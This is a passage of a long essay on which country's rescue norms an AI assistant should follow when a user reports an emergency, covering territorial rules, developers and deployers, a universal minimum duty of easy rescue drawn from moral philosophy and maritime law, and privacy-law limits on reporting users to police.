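This measure would detect an assistant that applied Ontario law to the traveller in Marseille. It works less well for message B, because it allows one place per query and message B involves two. Janowicz and colleagues also suggest averaging the divergence over many queries, but warn that averaging hides improbable cases. Emergencies are a tiny share of queries, so an assistant could have an excellent average and still fail in most emergencies.

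The premise that a territory has the right to set its own rules has the most support in this literature. Goldsmith and Wu argue that a single rule for six billion people would probably displease several billion of them. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related argument, that democratically enacted laws are a much more legitimate constraint on AI agents than moral principles from outside the law. A company in San Francisco has no obvious authority to overrule either France's parliament, which decided that people must help strangers in peril, or Ontario's legislature, which has not.

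But territorial rules can be bad. After yielding to France, Yahoo agreed to filter material for the Chinese government. In *Law and Order in Cyberspace*, Weitzner accuses Goldsmith and Wu of placing national sovereignty above all other moral and political values, and asks whether they would reject international human rights norms. The argument from democracy doesn't answer this objection, since many users live in countries where they can't vote out their lawmakers.

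Following the user's location could also make protection unequal. A man who collapses on a beach in Marseille shouldn't get more help from an assistant than one who collapses beside Lake Ontario. The best reply is that Ontario law doesn't forbid helping. Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with the law as a lower bound on how AI systems should behave, and a company can do more than the law requires. Its assistant could urge users in both places to call an ambulance and change only what it tells them about the law.

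OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), its policy on adapting models to different countries, takes roughly this approach. It allows for local laws and values, and OpenAI promises to tell users when the model has left something out because of a legal requirement. The policy also says that people should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". But that commitment covers only products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so it would not cover the Dublin travel app.

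### The developer's home

The argument for the developer's home has two premises:

1. A company can know, test and enforce one rule more reliably than many.
2. The developer makes the important decisions at home, so its home country should set the norm for them.

A single rule is easier to test than a separate rule for each country. A developer with 50 test emergencies needs 50 checks under one rule, but nearly 10,000 if it repeats them for every country. It must still check emergency numbers country by country.

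A company that applies one rule worldwide need not choose its home country's. In December 1995 the Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe couldn't yet block the groups in Germany alone, so it applied the German rule everywhere and blocked them for all its customers. Goldsmith adds that CompuServe later gave its German customers filtering software and looked for a way to block material by country. Companies might therefore apply the strictest rule worldwide only until they can separate their markets.

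*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) is the best-known account of how one jurisdiction's rules spread through companies without a treaty. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) explains two of Bradford's conditions for this spread. Companies must find it hard to divert their business away from the EU, and making a separate version for the EU market must be impractical or too expensive. Reichman and Purnhagen (2025), discussing Bradford's later work, accept that producing digital products solely for the EU makes little sense.

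Rescue norms are easy to vary by country, even if a whole model may not be. Kolt and colleagues suggest putting jurisdictional rules in the instructions a system receives and letting it look up local law as needed. Neither requires a new model for a country such as France. Facebook varied its practice by market in 2017, when it left the EU out of its system for finding suicidal users.

Researchers also disagree about how far Europe's AI rules will spread. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted a considerable effect. Crum thinks it more likely that governments will experiment and borrow from each other. According to the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), technology firms are increasingly withholding new services from Europeans, although the main causes of the Brussels effect remain. The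 duty to report suspected threats to life under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is therefore unlikely to become worldwide practice just because large companies must follow it in Europe.

The most serious objection to using the norm of the developer's home is that it exports one country's view of what strangers owe each other. Goldsmith and Wu made this complaint about hopes for an internet built on "the idiosyncratic values of the American First Amendment". California's rule that strangers generally owe each other no rescue is just as local, and applying it would give the wrong answer to message A.

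A defender could reply that a developer can do more than California requires, as OpenAI does in saying that its models should urge people everywhere to get help. But that norm comes from OpenAI's policy, not Californian law, so the company needs another reason to apply it in France. It might appeal to a moral minimum that holds everywhere, but then the company's location no longer matters.

California's own legislation also counts against using the developer's home as the source of the norm. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a comparison of AI rules, explains that the state's AI laws apply according to where users are, not where a company is registered. SB 243, the state's chatbot law, is one example. A San Francisco developer that consulted it about a traveller in Marseille might find that it was written mainly for users in California.

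The second premise is right about where companies make many of their decisions. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California law. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) explains that the parents blame choices in ChatGPT's design. They want the court to order OpenAI to add age checks and parental controls, and to end conversations about self-harm automatically. If OpenAI kept one version of the product, such an order would change it for users everywhere.

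A court in Dakar would find it much harder to enforce a ruling against the developer than a court in the developer's home country would. Goldsmith notes that a country can generally enforce its laws only against people who are there or have assets there, unless it can get a judgment enforced abroad or have them extradited. The developer's home therefore has unusual power over the product. But the power to enforce a norm doesn't make it the right one, and a Californian court can apply German law when its choice-of-law rules require it.

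A company might also choose where to be based because of the laws there. Goldsmith compares this to reincorporating elsewhere to escape mandatory rules. In an extreme case, Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea, was promoted in 1999 as a haven from government regulation. Kerr reports that the haven failed partly because nobody would cooperate with businesses based there. A large AI developer would find such a move even harder because it needs engineers, data centres and banks.

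However, the norm can change even if no one moves. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that companies can take a model from one jurisdiction to another with little effort. If the Dublin firm replaced its San Francisco model overnight with one trained in Hangzhou, a rule based on the developer's home would put the traveller under Chinese norms. She would have no reason to expect this and might never learn who trained either model.

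### The deployer's home

The deployer is closer to the user than the developer is, which suggests a third argument:

1. The deployer has the contract with the user.
2. It knows the setting in which people use the assistant.
3. It makes the promises that users rely on.

The contract is weaker support for following Irish norms than it looks. Goldsmith distinguishes default laws, which people can change by agreement, from mandatory laws, which they can't. One main purpose of mandatory laws is to protect third parties. The traveller and the Dublin firm can agree on what happens to her deposit if she cancels a hotel, but her brother hasn't agreed to anything. The contract still helps decide who should act, since the Dublin firm probably has the traveller's phone number, but it doesn't follow that Irish norms should determine how the firm uses that number.

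The deployer's knowledge of the setting is also a good reason to give it a role. A travel company knows that many of its users are abroad, so it should tell the model which country they are in. But the company may have little connection to Ireland beyond being registered in Dublin, with its staff in Lisbon and its customers everywhere. Using its main place of business instead of its registered office would prevent the worst results, but Portuguese norms would have no more to do with the brother in Montreal than Irish ones.

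Deployers also far outnumber developers, and many are small. *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, David Post's 2002 reply to Goldsmith, argues that the scale of online activity matters because cross-border cases that were once unusual have become routine. This objection has some force for a company of three people whose app is available in 100 countries. Such a company can't learn every country's rescue law or employ someone to review messages overnight. A rule based on its home would remove the need to learn those laws, but not the need for overnight review.

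The better solution is for the developer to supply emergency behaviour that works without effort by the deployer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* stresses how much influence the suppliers of large models have over the companies that build on them. Suppliers could use that influence to provide a maintained list of emergency numbers and a way to report urgent cases.

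A deployer's strongest claim to set the norm comes from its promises to users. Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine Counsel, considers whether an English court would hold a chatbot provider liable for careless false statements, and argues that the scope of its duty would depend heavily on what the provider had represented that the chatbot could do. A general disclaimer shouldn't reduce the duty to nothing, and users shouldn't be able to enlarge it by tricking the chatbot into saying something strange. If a Dublin firm advertises round-the-clock emergency support, it should provide that support to a customer who relied on the advertisement, even if she read it in Toronto and needed help in Marseille. The firm therefore has a reason to keep its promise wherever its customers are, but the promise gives it no reason to apply Irish norms there.

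### The location of the person in danger

An assistant has reason to follow the norms of the place where the endangered person is, because help usually has to come from there and the harm will occur there. Goldsmith argues from the location of the harm that a country has a legitimate interest in regulating activity that harms people on its territory. In message B, following these norms also respects the brother's *right* to assistance, which Quebec's Charter gives to anyone whose life is in peril. If the assistant followed the norms of the user's location instead, whether he had a claim to help would depend on where his sister had gone on holiday.

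The main difficulty is that an assistant usually learns where the victim is only if the user says so. The user in message B does. If she hadn't, the assistant could ask her, and the call-taker would need the answer anyway. The assistant should use the user's location when nothing suggests that the victim is elsewhere.

This rule could also surprise the user, since people on holiday in France don't expect Quebec's norms to apply to them. That would be a serious objection if Quebec were going to punish her, but it is much weaker when the only consequence is that an app urges her to get help for her brother, or that a company gives Montreal's emergency services information that might save him. The case is harder when the endangered person's local norms would make things worse for him, for example because the police there would treat him as a criminal.

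### The traveller's own nationality

Goldsmith suggests using citizenship, domicile or habitual residence when it is hard to tell where an online event happened. These have the advantage of staying the same when a person travels. International law also lets a country regulate what its citizens do abroad.

Nationality is a poor basis for choosing a rescue norm. The traveller is Canadian, but Canada leaves the general duty to rescue to its provinces, and Ontario's rule differs from Quebec's, so her nationality doesn't determine which should count. The same problem arises for Americans, since Vermont and California have different rules. Using her residence would at least select Ontario's rule, but then two women standing beside the same unconscious man in Marseille could get different advice because one lives in Toronto and the other in Lyon. On Miller's account of the duty to rescue, nationality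 makes no difference to what they owe him.

The company would also have to find out the traveller's nationality, and some people have two. Origin does matter in an example from Janowicz and colleagues, who argue that a system can't make appropriate statements about Kashmir without knowing both where a user comes from and where she is. In an emergency, a user's origin might help the assistant choose a language or suggest a consulate, but it shouldn't affect how hard the assistant tries to get the brother an ambulance.

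### Message B under each rule

The table applies each rule literally to the traveller's message about her brother's overdose. The third column treats the selected law as the norm for her, whether or not a court would apply it.

| Rule | Norm it selects | Must she get help for him? | What the norm asks of the companies | Number a literal-minded assistant would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's location | France | Yes, with a criminal penalty | Possibly to act, if someone in authority knows he is in peril and nobody is helping | 112 or 15, which can't send an ambulance to Montreal |
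| Developer's home | California | No general duty | At most, to refer her to a crisis line | 911, which her phone would probably connect to French services |
| Deployer's home | Ireland | No general duty | To keep any promise of help | 112 or 999, with the same problem |
| Endangered person's location | Quebec | Yes, or she may owe damages | Possibly to call for help, if the Charter's duty covers companies | 911, dialled by someone in Montreal, or a direct number that works from abroad |
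| Her nationality | Canada, which doesn't settle it; residence selects Ontario | No general duty in Ontario | Nothing clear, since neither company is Canadian | 911, with the same problem as under California's norm |

The "no general duty" entries apply if she and her brother are adults and she isn't responsible for his care. Under common law, being someone's sister isn't usually enough by itself to create a duty to rescue.

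The rules disagree about her legal duty, but none of them forbids her to help or forbids the assistant to urge her to. Under all five, the assistant could give the same first reply, telling her to have someone in Montreal dial 911 for an ambulance now and to find out exactly where he is. Four of the five literal answers in the last column are useless because the right number depends on where the ambulance has to go, not on what anyone thinks about duties to strangers.

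The company's preferred rule shouldn't change what the assistant says about the law either. If the traveller asks whether she has to do anything, she needs to know the legal consequences she could face if she doesn't. French law probably applies because she would be failing to act in France, and her brother or his family might be able to rely on Quebec's Charter. An assistant set to follow Irish norms would still mislead her if it said she had no duty.

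The choice of rule matters more if she won't help. Suppose she adds she is tired of her brother's crises and is going to bed. The assistant should still urge her to call, and should ask her for his address before she leaves. If she stops replying and an employee reads the conversation, the company has to decide whether to contact Montreal's emergency services itself. Californian, Irish and Ontario norms would probably let it do nothing. The French and Quebec norms give it a reason to call, although a court might not hold either company to them.

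Goldsmith considers it legitimate to apply different laws to different parts of a complicated transaction, and a company can do the same with norms. It can choose the emergency number by the brother's location and base the legal information on whichever laws bind his sister. In deciding whether to call for help itself, the company has more reason to follow Quebec's norm than Ireland's or California's, because the brother, who will die if nobody acts, is in Quebec.

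## A minimum duty of easy rescue that applies everywhere

An assistant could give the same first reply to message B whether it followed French, Californian, Irish, Quebec or Ontario norms. So a company might not need to pick a country before its assistant tells someone how to get an ambulance. The company could adopt a minimum set of emergency responses everywhere, but to defend it, the company would have to show that people with very different views about rescue could accept it.

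Many traditions have long agreed about the easiest cases. *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015) notes that Mencius, in ancient China, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, in 1971, both used the example of a child in danger. Mencius thought that anyone who saw the child would feel alarm and compassion. Jewish law makes rescue a duty. According to *What Would Have Seinfeld Done Had He Lived in a Jewish State?*, a rabbinic work from about 200 CE requires a man who sees another drowning to save him, and the duty can apply even when helping is dangerous or inconvenient. Traditions disagree about how much a rescuer must risk, but it is hard to find one that approves of ignoring the child when helping takes almost no effort or risk.

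### The moral arguments for easy rescue

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (reproduced by Giving What We Can) during a humanitarian crisis in East Bengal. He argues that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. His weaker version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Under either version, someone who passes a shallow pond must wade in to save a drowning child, since muddy clothes hardly matter.

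Singer denies that distance matters in itself, though he accepts that someone nearby may be better placed to judge what a victim needs. He also denies that the presence of other possible helpers reduces anyone's obligation. On Miller's account of rescue, the Dublin firm has hardly encountered the man on the beach. Singer would reply that an emergency number is as useful from Dublin as from someone on the same beach. He would also reject the excuse that the San Francisco developer could have supplied the number instead.

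Singer's principle sets no point at which a company has done enough. Users may report thousands of emergencies a day to a widely used assistant, and even the weaker version of the principle requires the next rescue as long as it takes little sacrifice.

T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle deals with this better. Under this principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if you can do so by making "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice" (quoted in Melkevik). In Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A drowning man has a powerful reason to reject a rule that lets people ignore him, while the passer-by can object only to a small sacrifice. Scanlon also counts earlier sacrifices, so a long series of small rescues can eventually become too much to ask. For an AI company, another automatic reply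 costs almost nothing, but employing people to investigate every worrying conversation could cost a great deal, so the principle supports requiring the reply more clearly than the investigation.

While Singer and Scanlon discuss what is morally wrong, Weinrib argues that judges should make easy rescue a *legal* duty. His argument starts from contract law, which usually lets people who own something others need name their price. But in Post v. Jones, the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that rescuers had imposed on whalers marooned in the Arctic. A bystander who demanded money before throwing a rope to a drowning man couldn't enforce the bargain either. Weinrib argues that since the law already denies the bystander the freedom to sell the rescue, making him throw the rope takes away little of value.

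Weinrib thinks that both utilitarians and followers of Kant should accept a duty of easy rescue. Limiting the duty to emergencies answers a worry utilitarians might have about a general duty to help, which is that people would stop looking after themselves. Hardly anyone puts themselves in danger because a stranger might save them. The Kantian argument is that nobody can pursue any project without life and health, so anyone who claims a right to pursue their own projects must recognise the same claim in others. An emergency determines which person they owe help.

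### The case against a legal duty

In 1973, the American law professor Richard Epstein made the best-known case against a legal duty to rescue, which Weinrib quotes and answers. Epstein argued that people should be liable for the harm they cause, and a bystander who ignores a drowning man didn't put him in the water. Forcing the bystander to help would treat his time and abilities as if they belonged to somebody else.

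Epstein also doubts that the law could stop at easy rescues. If it can make someone throw a rope, it might also make a rich person donate to charity whenever someone would otherwise almost certainly die. Limiting the duty to rescues that cause little inconvenience wouldn't work either, because a victim could offer to pay the rescuer's costs, and then almost any demand would become "easy". Weinrib calls this the most powerful objection to a legal duty. He answers that money for the needy can come from taxes and a welfare system, which can share the burden fairly, while a drowning man can't wait for either. Courts already make similar distinctions. In a 1971 London case, judges accepted that necessity can sometimes excuse trespass, but refused to let homeless people rely on it to occupy empty houses.

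That answer works well for one person beside one pool but less well for an AI company, because emergencies that are exceptional for each user are routine for the company. An emergency also doesn't single out the company the way it singles out the only swimmer on a beach. The case for expecting the company to help has to rest mainly on how little each reply requires of it and on the fact that the user has turned to its product for help.

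Melkevik adds several practical objections. A state that wants to save lives could hire lifeguards or install streetlights with the money it would spend on prosecuting bystanders. Strong swimmers might avoid crowded beaches if being there could make them liable. And if the law forces everyone to help, no one can tell who is generous. Most of these objections have little force against requiring software to send a message, and the one about generosity doesn't apply to software. The worry about avoidance does apply to developers, since one facing heavy liability might train its assistant to refuse medical questions altogether. A minimum duty that is clearly defined and easy to meet gives the developer less reason to do that.

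Many of these writers accept that people morally ought to help. Asked whether you should save drowning children, Melkevik answers "Obviously", and Epstein concedes that ignoring someone in need can be outrageous. The anarchist William Godwin thought morality could demand extreme sacrifices for strangers but the law should not. Scordato defends the American no-duty rule in *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue*, but admits that it badly misrepresents conventional morality. The disagreement is still deep, and *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue* attributes the rule's survival both to doubts about whether a duty is justified in principle and to the difficulty of enforcing one.

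But those doubts are about compulsion, and a developer that chooses to make its assistant urge people to call an ambulance compels nobody. If it also forbids deployers to switch the advice off, it does so by contract, and libertarians generally want courts to uphold contracts. They could therefore accept the minimum as company policy. They would object again if a statute required it, and in the United States a company might also argue that the government was forcing it to speak. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled against a Californian law that made pregnancy centres display certain notices.

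### A worldwide rule that already exists at sea

Countries that reject a general duty to rescue on land accept one at sea. Under American federal law, for example, a ship's master can be imprisoned for failing to help someone in danger of being lost at sea.

The main treaty texts appear in *Legal Framework* (2025), published by the Cranston Inquiry, a British inquiry into a fatal Channel crossing. Under Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state must require the masters of ships flying its flag to help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost. It must also require them to go as fast as possible to people in distress once they learn that help is needed, so far as this can reasonably be expected of them. Neither duty requires a master to put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger.

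The SOLAS Convention, a treaty on safety at sea, places a duty directly on ships' masters. A master who receives a distress signal "from any source" and is in a position to help must go to assist. A master who can't go, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must write the reason in the ship's log. A third treaty, on search and rescue, requires states to ensure help for people in distress whatever their nationality or status.

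Tomas Heidar, a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, describes the duty as applying to all vessels in all areas of the sea. But it binds only some of the people connected with a ship. The 1910 *Brussels Convention* put the duty on the master, who had to help even an enemy, and expressly exempted the ship's owner from liability if the master failed.

The flag state, the country whose flag a ship flies, must write the duty into national law and enforce it. Each master therefore answers to at least one government, wherever the ship is. Other countries can also enforce the duty. Britain applies its rules to most foreign ships in its waters, and South Africa's *Wreck and Salvage Act, 1996* covers all ships, wherever they are registered.

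An AI assistant has no flag state, so the closest equivalent would be for each country to supervise the developers based there. Shipping shows the weakness of that arrangement, since owners often register ships in countries with which they have little connection. But registering in a lax country changes only who enforces the duty to rescue, not what the treaties require. A common duty enforced by individual countries is a better model for AI than letting each developer's home country define the duty for the rest of the world.

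Under SOLAS, a signal is enough to trigger the master's duty, even if the master hasn't seen the emergency, so there is already a precedent for a duty based on information received from far away. The log entry also creates a record of decisions not to help. An AI company could likewise ask its reviewers to write a short note explaining why they took no further action after reading about an emergency.

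#### How well states and ships keep the rule

Nobody seems to have a reliable worldwide compliance rate. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has audited states' compliance with SOLAS since 2016, but its published summaries are anonymous, so a passenger can't use them to find out which flag states neglect their duties.

Verfassungsblog's *A Duty to Rescue* (2023) discusses two well-known disasters from 2023. According to a Médecins Sans Frontières report, authorities knew hours beforehand that migrants were in distress but did not launch rescue operations. At least 94 people died off Cutro in Italy. Off Pylos in Greece, at least 78 died and an estimated 500 were still missing. These cases are evidence of failures by coastal authorities, but they don't show how often the masters of merchant ships ignore a distress call.

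The law is also unclear about what happens after a rescue. *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* (2022) finds no clear treaty rules on where survivors should go ashore. BIICL, a British institute for international law, adds that the treaties' drafters didn't plan for migration on today's scale. In 2020 the tanker Maersk Etienne picked up 27 people near Malta and then waited more than five weeks for somewhere to take them. A captain who remembers that case has a reason to ignore people in distress. The sea rule seems to work worst when a rescue leaves someone with a large continuing burden, and a minimum duty for AI assistants should avoid creating such a burden.

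### What human rights law adds

Human rights treaties protect life almost everywhere, but they mainly oblige governments. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, guarantees the right to life in article 6. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2018 that states must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private people and companies.

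In 2021 the same committee found that Italy had violated the right to life by responding too slowly to a sinking boat in 2013. More than 200 people died. The boat was in Malta's search and rescue zone, but the people on board had phoned the Italian rescue centre, and the committee thought this contact had helped to create a special relationship of dependency. A lawyer might make the same argument for a user who turns to an assistant in an emergency, but it would be weak because the decision concerned a state with ships nearby.

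The European Court of Human Rights set a similar test for the police in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). The police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime. Neither company in message C has this duty. But if one of them told the German police, the police would have to respond, so a report can create a new legal obligation. The court has also said that the state's duty can extend to emergency services once someone has reported an accident to the authorities.

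The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products. The principles aren't binding and contain no general duty to rescue strangers. Human rights law gives governments a good reason to require a minimum duty of rescue from AI companies, but it doesn't impose one on the travel app.

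### The asymmetry argument

The best legal argument for a universal minimum is that failing to help where the law requires it is a worse mistake than helping where it doesn't. If an assistant says nothing where help is required, its user may face punishment and the victim may not get an ambulance. Helping is almost always legal even where it isn't required, so an assistant that always gives safety information and a local emergency contact will rarely break any law. A company that is unsure which norm applies should therefore have its assistant always provide both.

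#### Whether helping is always lawful

General bans on helping are rare, but even lawful help can end in a lawsuit. Melkevik describes the case of Peng Yu, a young man who took an injured woman to hospital in Nanjing, China, in 2006. She accused him of knocking her down. The court ordered him to pay 40% of her medical costs, reasoning that he wouldn't have helped if he hadn't been responsible. An official said in 2012 that Peng had admitted colliding with her, but by then the case had become a famous warning against helping strangers. China has protected volunteers from civil liability since 2017.

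The argument also applies only to what the assistant tells the user. Giving the user's information to the authorities can break privacy law, and in some places a call to the police could put the victim in danger. Even safety information can create liability if it is wrong, which is a reason to keep it short and standard.

#### Whether a phone number is enough

After an assistant gives a user the emergency number, she still has a duty to call, and in France she may have to do more. Verfassungsblog mentions a French court that convicted a man who ran for help when he could have held out a pole to his drowning son-in-law. It is untested whether giving the number would satisfy any duty the company itself has under French or Quebec law. Following the minimum makes a breach less likely but doesn't guarantee compliance.

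#### What false alarms cost

Suppose an assistant handles a billion messages a day, and one in 100,000 concerns a real emergency. It recognises 95% of these but also gives emergency advice in response to one in 1,000 ordinary messages. Each day it would then help with 9,500 emergencies and interrupt about a million people who don't need help, including novelists and medical students. If each interruption takes five seconds, other users together lose about nine minutes for each emergency the assistant helps with. Losing nine minutes is well worth it to save a life, and still reasonable if most of the 9,500 would have called for help anyway.

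The calculation changes if the advice leads to unnecessary calls. If 1% of the million people phoned for help, they would make 10,000 needless calls a day, more than the number of real emergencies the assistant caught. Emergency services around the world could probably handle these, since Americans alone make roughly 650,000 emergency calls a day. But if the assistant itself phoned every time, its million false calls would exceed the American total. Call centres near American ski resorts have already had this problem on a small scale, when phones and watches mistook skiers' falls for car crashes.

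Scale is therefore a strong objection to automatic calls but a weak one to giving users information. The assistant should still be selective about when it gives that information, because users who see a crisis banner under every murder mystery will learn to ignore it. It should consider the whole conversation and, if unsure, ask whether the situation is real.

#### Whether a tool can owe a duty

Duties to rescue belong to people, and software can't owe one, but that doesn't rule out a minimum duty. A ship can't owe a duty either, so the law of the sea puts duties on ships' masters and on states.

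Crewless ships make the comparison closer. Some writers argue that nobody can reasonably expect them to rescue people, but Halog replies in *(No) Help in Sight?* that designers could give them equipment for climbing aboard, a shelter with food and water, and the ability to carry survivors to shore. He argues that a duty to rescue includes a duty to prepare for it, so a flag state can't excuse a ship from rescuing people on the grounds that it lacks these things. The draft IMO code he examines similarly calls for a way for survivors to talk to the remote operators and rescue equipment that works without a crew.

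The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model doesn't know the emergency number in Senegal. The model can't be at fault, but the developer could have given it a list of emergency numbers. The comparison is limited because Halog applies a duty that treaties already impose on ships, and no treaty imposes one on AI companies. It can be used to rebut the claim that such a duty would make no sense, but not to settle whether there should be one.

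### What the minimum would contain

The minimum should apply when a message suggests that a real person may soon die or suffer serious injury. That person could be the user, someone nearby or someone in another country. The assistant would then do five things:

1. Tell the user at the start of the reply to contact the emergency services.
2. Give a contact that can send help to where the victim is, and name the country or ask about the location if it is unclear.
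3. Add one or two steps from standard first-aid or safety guidance that an untrained person can take without serious danger.
4. Make clear that it hasn't called anyone, unless it really has.
5. Stay available, and urge the user again if she hesitates or refuses.

No deployer should be able to switch off this minimum duty. Anthropic already applies the same rule to basic safety information. The developer should supply the list of emergency contacts and test it regularly.

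The minimum would leave out referrals to the police, messages to relatives and any requirement that employees read conversations, because the moral arguments for *easy* rescue don't establish when these more intrusive steps are justified. It should also leave out automatic calls until they produce far fewer false alarms. The assistant can help with long-term needs such as hunger or homelessness, but the minimum should not include them because a duty to help would be open to Epstein's objection about charity. Legal information is also excluded because it has to vary by country.

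Singer would probably consider this minimum far too modest for companies with so much money. They are free to do more, and countries can require them to. The minimum is small so that a court in Paris, a legislator in Ontario and a libertarian in California could all accept an assistant that follows it.

### The reply to message A

If the Dublin firm has passed on that the traveller is in France, a good reply to her question about the collapsed man would be:

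"Call 112 now and put your phone on speaker. Tell them exactly where you are on the beach. If he doesn't respond and isn't breathing normally, push hard and fast on the centre of his chest until help arrives, and ask someone to find a defibrillator. I can't make the call for you. Yes, French law generally requires you to help."

The first sentence tells her the most important thing, in case she stops reading there. The answer to her legal question comes last because she doesn't need it to dial. Nothing in the reply requires her to take a serious risk or shares her information with anyone.

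On a beach in Ontario, the emergency number would be 911, and the assistant would end by telling her that strangers there generally have no legal duty to help but that she should call anyway. The first-aid advice would stay the same.

She might write back that the man has sat up and says he is fine. If she has already dialled, the assistant should tell her to stay on the line and explain what has changed, because call-takers often have to ring back when someone hangs up. People who collapse can feel better for a few minutes and then get worse, so the call-taker should decide whether he still needs an ambulance.

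## When one norm requires what another forbids

Real conflicts between norms arise mainly when helping means passing a user's words to someone else. The asymmetry argument for always urging people to call for help doesn't apply to such disclosure. Privacy law restricts it nearly everywhere, and in some places the officials who receive the information may hurt the person it was meant to protect.

### What privacy law allows in an emergency

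Four privacy laws that are likely to apply to an AI company have emergency exceptions, which permit the company to disclose information but don't require it to.

| Law | What counts as an emergency | Who can receive the information | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR, articles 6(1)(d) and 9(2)(c) | Disclosure is necessary to protect someone's vital interests | Anyone who needs it | For health data, the person concerned must be unable to consent |
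| US, Stored Communications Act, section 2702(b)(8) | The company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | A federal, state or local body in the US | Foreign police don't qualify |
| Canada, PIPEDA, section 7(3)(e) | A threat to someone's life, health or security | Anyone who needs it because of the emergency | The company must promptly tell the person concerned in writing |
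| Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, article 18 | Disclosure is clearly necessary for an urgent interest in someone's life, body or property | A third party | It must not unfairly harm anyone's interests |

Under the GDPR, Europe's general privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for anything it does with personal data. Article 6(1)(d) allows uses that are necessary to protect someone's vital interests, including those of a person other than the one the data is about. In message C, the Dublin firm could use it to give the German police the traveller's name, her threat and her hotel. If article 18 of the Digital Services Act applied to the firm, it could instead rely on the GDPR's basis for processing that a law requires.

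Health data needs a further justification. Article 9(2)(c) applies only when the person can't consent, so it covers an unconscious man but not a traveller typing threats, who could consent and would surely refuse. If her messages also described her psychiatric treatment, the firm should send the police the threat but leave out the treatment, unless another exception applied. The firm can't tell from message B whether the brother is still awake, but it would be perverse to wait until he passed out. A regulator is very unlikely to punish a company for assuming that a man who has just taken an overdose can't give valid consent.

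The Stored Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), generally forbids certain online services to reveal what their customers write. Under one exception, a company "may divulge" messages to a "governmental entity" in an emergency. The emergency can involve danger to any person, but the definition in Civic Source's *Section 2711* limits governmental entities to American ones. The San Francisco developer could therefore phone the FBI about message C and ask it to alert Berlin, but phoning the Berlin police directly might break the act. Another clause allows a company to give customer records, such as a name and address, to anyone except a governmental entity. Read literally, that clause would let the developer tell the Berlin police who the traveller is, but not what she wrote.

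It is unclear how far the act covers chatbots. The Canadian Press reported in December that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. When a company stores or processes data for customers, the act protects messages only if the company isn't authorized to read them for other purposes. Many AI companies' terms allow them to review conversations or train on them. Users can also consent to disclosure.

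The act's little-known reporting requirement would be worth copying. Each year the attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures from, and summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases it closed without criminal charges. This is closer to a count of false alarms than anything in California's chatbot law or Canada's Bill C-34.

Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, can bind foreign AI companies. In May 2026 the privacy commissioner found that OpenAI's initial training of ChatGPT had not respected Canadian privacy laws (Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*). PIPEDA's emergency exception allows disclosure to a wide range of recipients, such as the Berlin police or a neighbour with a key. But the company must then write to the person whose information it disclosed, and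 telling a violent user that someone has reported her could make matters worse. A separate exception, for reports to a government institution about a crime that someone is about to commit, does not require this notice. Quebec's own privacy law for businesses expressly allows disclosure to prevent a suicide when the risk of death is serious and urgent.

These exceptions remove most of the apparent conflicts, since a company can obey both a law that requires a report and a law that permits one. A real contradiction arises only when one place requires a report and another prohibits it with no suitable exception. The most likely example is the EU's article 18 and the Stored Communications Act. If both covered the same company, EU law would require it to give the French and German police everything relevant about message C, and American law would forbid it to send them her words.

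Congress recognised a similar problem in 2018, when it found that companies face "potential conflicting legal obligations" over foreign demands for data. It added an exception for orders from governments that have an approved agreement with the United States. That exception wouldn't cover a report under article 18, because the report isn't a response to an order. The company would have to rely on the user's consent, or have a European subsidiary hold the data and make the report.

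### Two lawsuits a Korean company could face

Companies more often face two uncertain legal risks than two clear, conflicting commands. Jeong Ho-seon (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang, applied Korean law to the Tumbler Ridge facts in an October column for the news site iNews24. Jeong concluded that a company would risk a negligence claim if it stayed silent and a privacy claim if it reported the user.

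The negligence claim would need a duty to act, which in Korea can come from a statute, an agreement or general principles of reason. No statute requires a private platform to report a plot to commit an ordinary violent crime, so victims would probably have to rely on general principles. They could hardly use product liability instead, because the Korean act covers only movable goods, not a model running in the cloud.

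The privacy claim would depend on whether the danger was urgent enough for article 18. The urgency of a threat with no date, like the shooter's in June 2025, is highly debatable.

The company's legal risk from the user seems greater than its risk from the victims, though Jeong presents the two side by side. The victims would have to persuade a court to recognise a duty that no statute contains, while the user would start with a statutory right and the company would have to show that an exception applies. A cautious Korean lawyer might therefore advise the company not to report a vague threat. For message C, though, the exception very probably applies and reporting is the safer choice.

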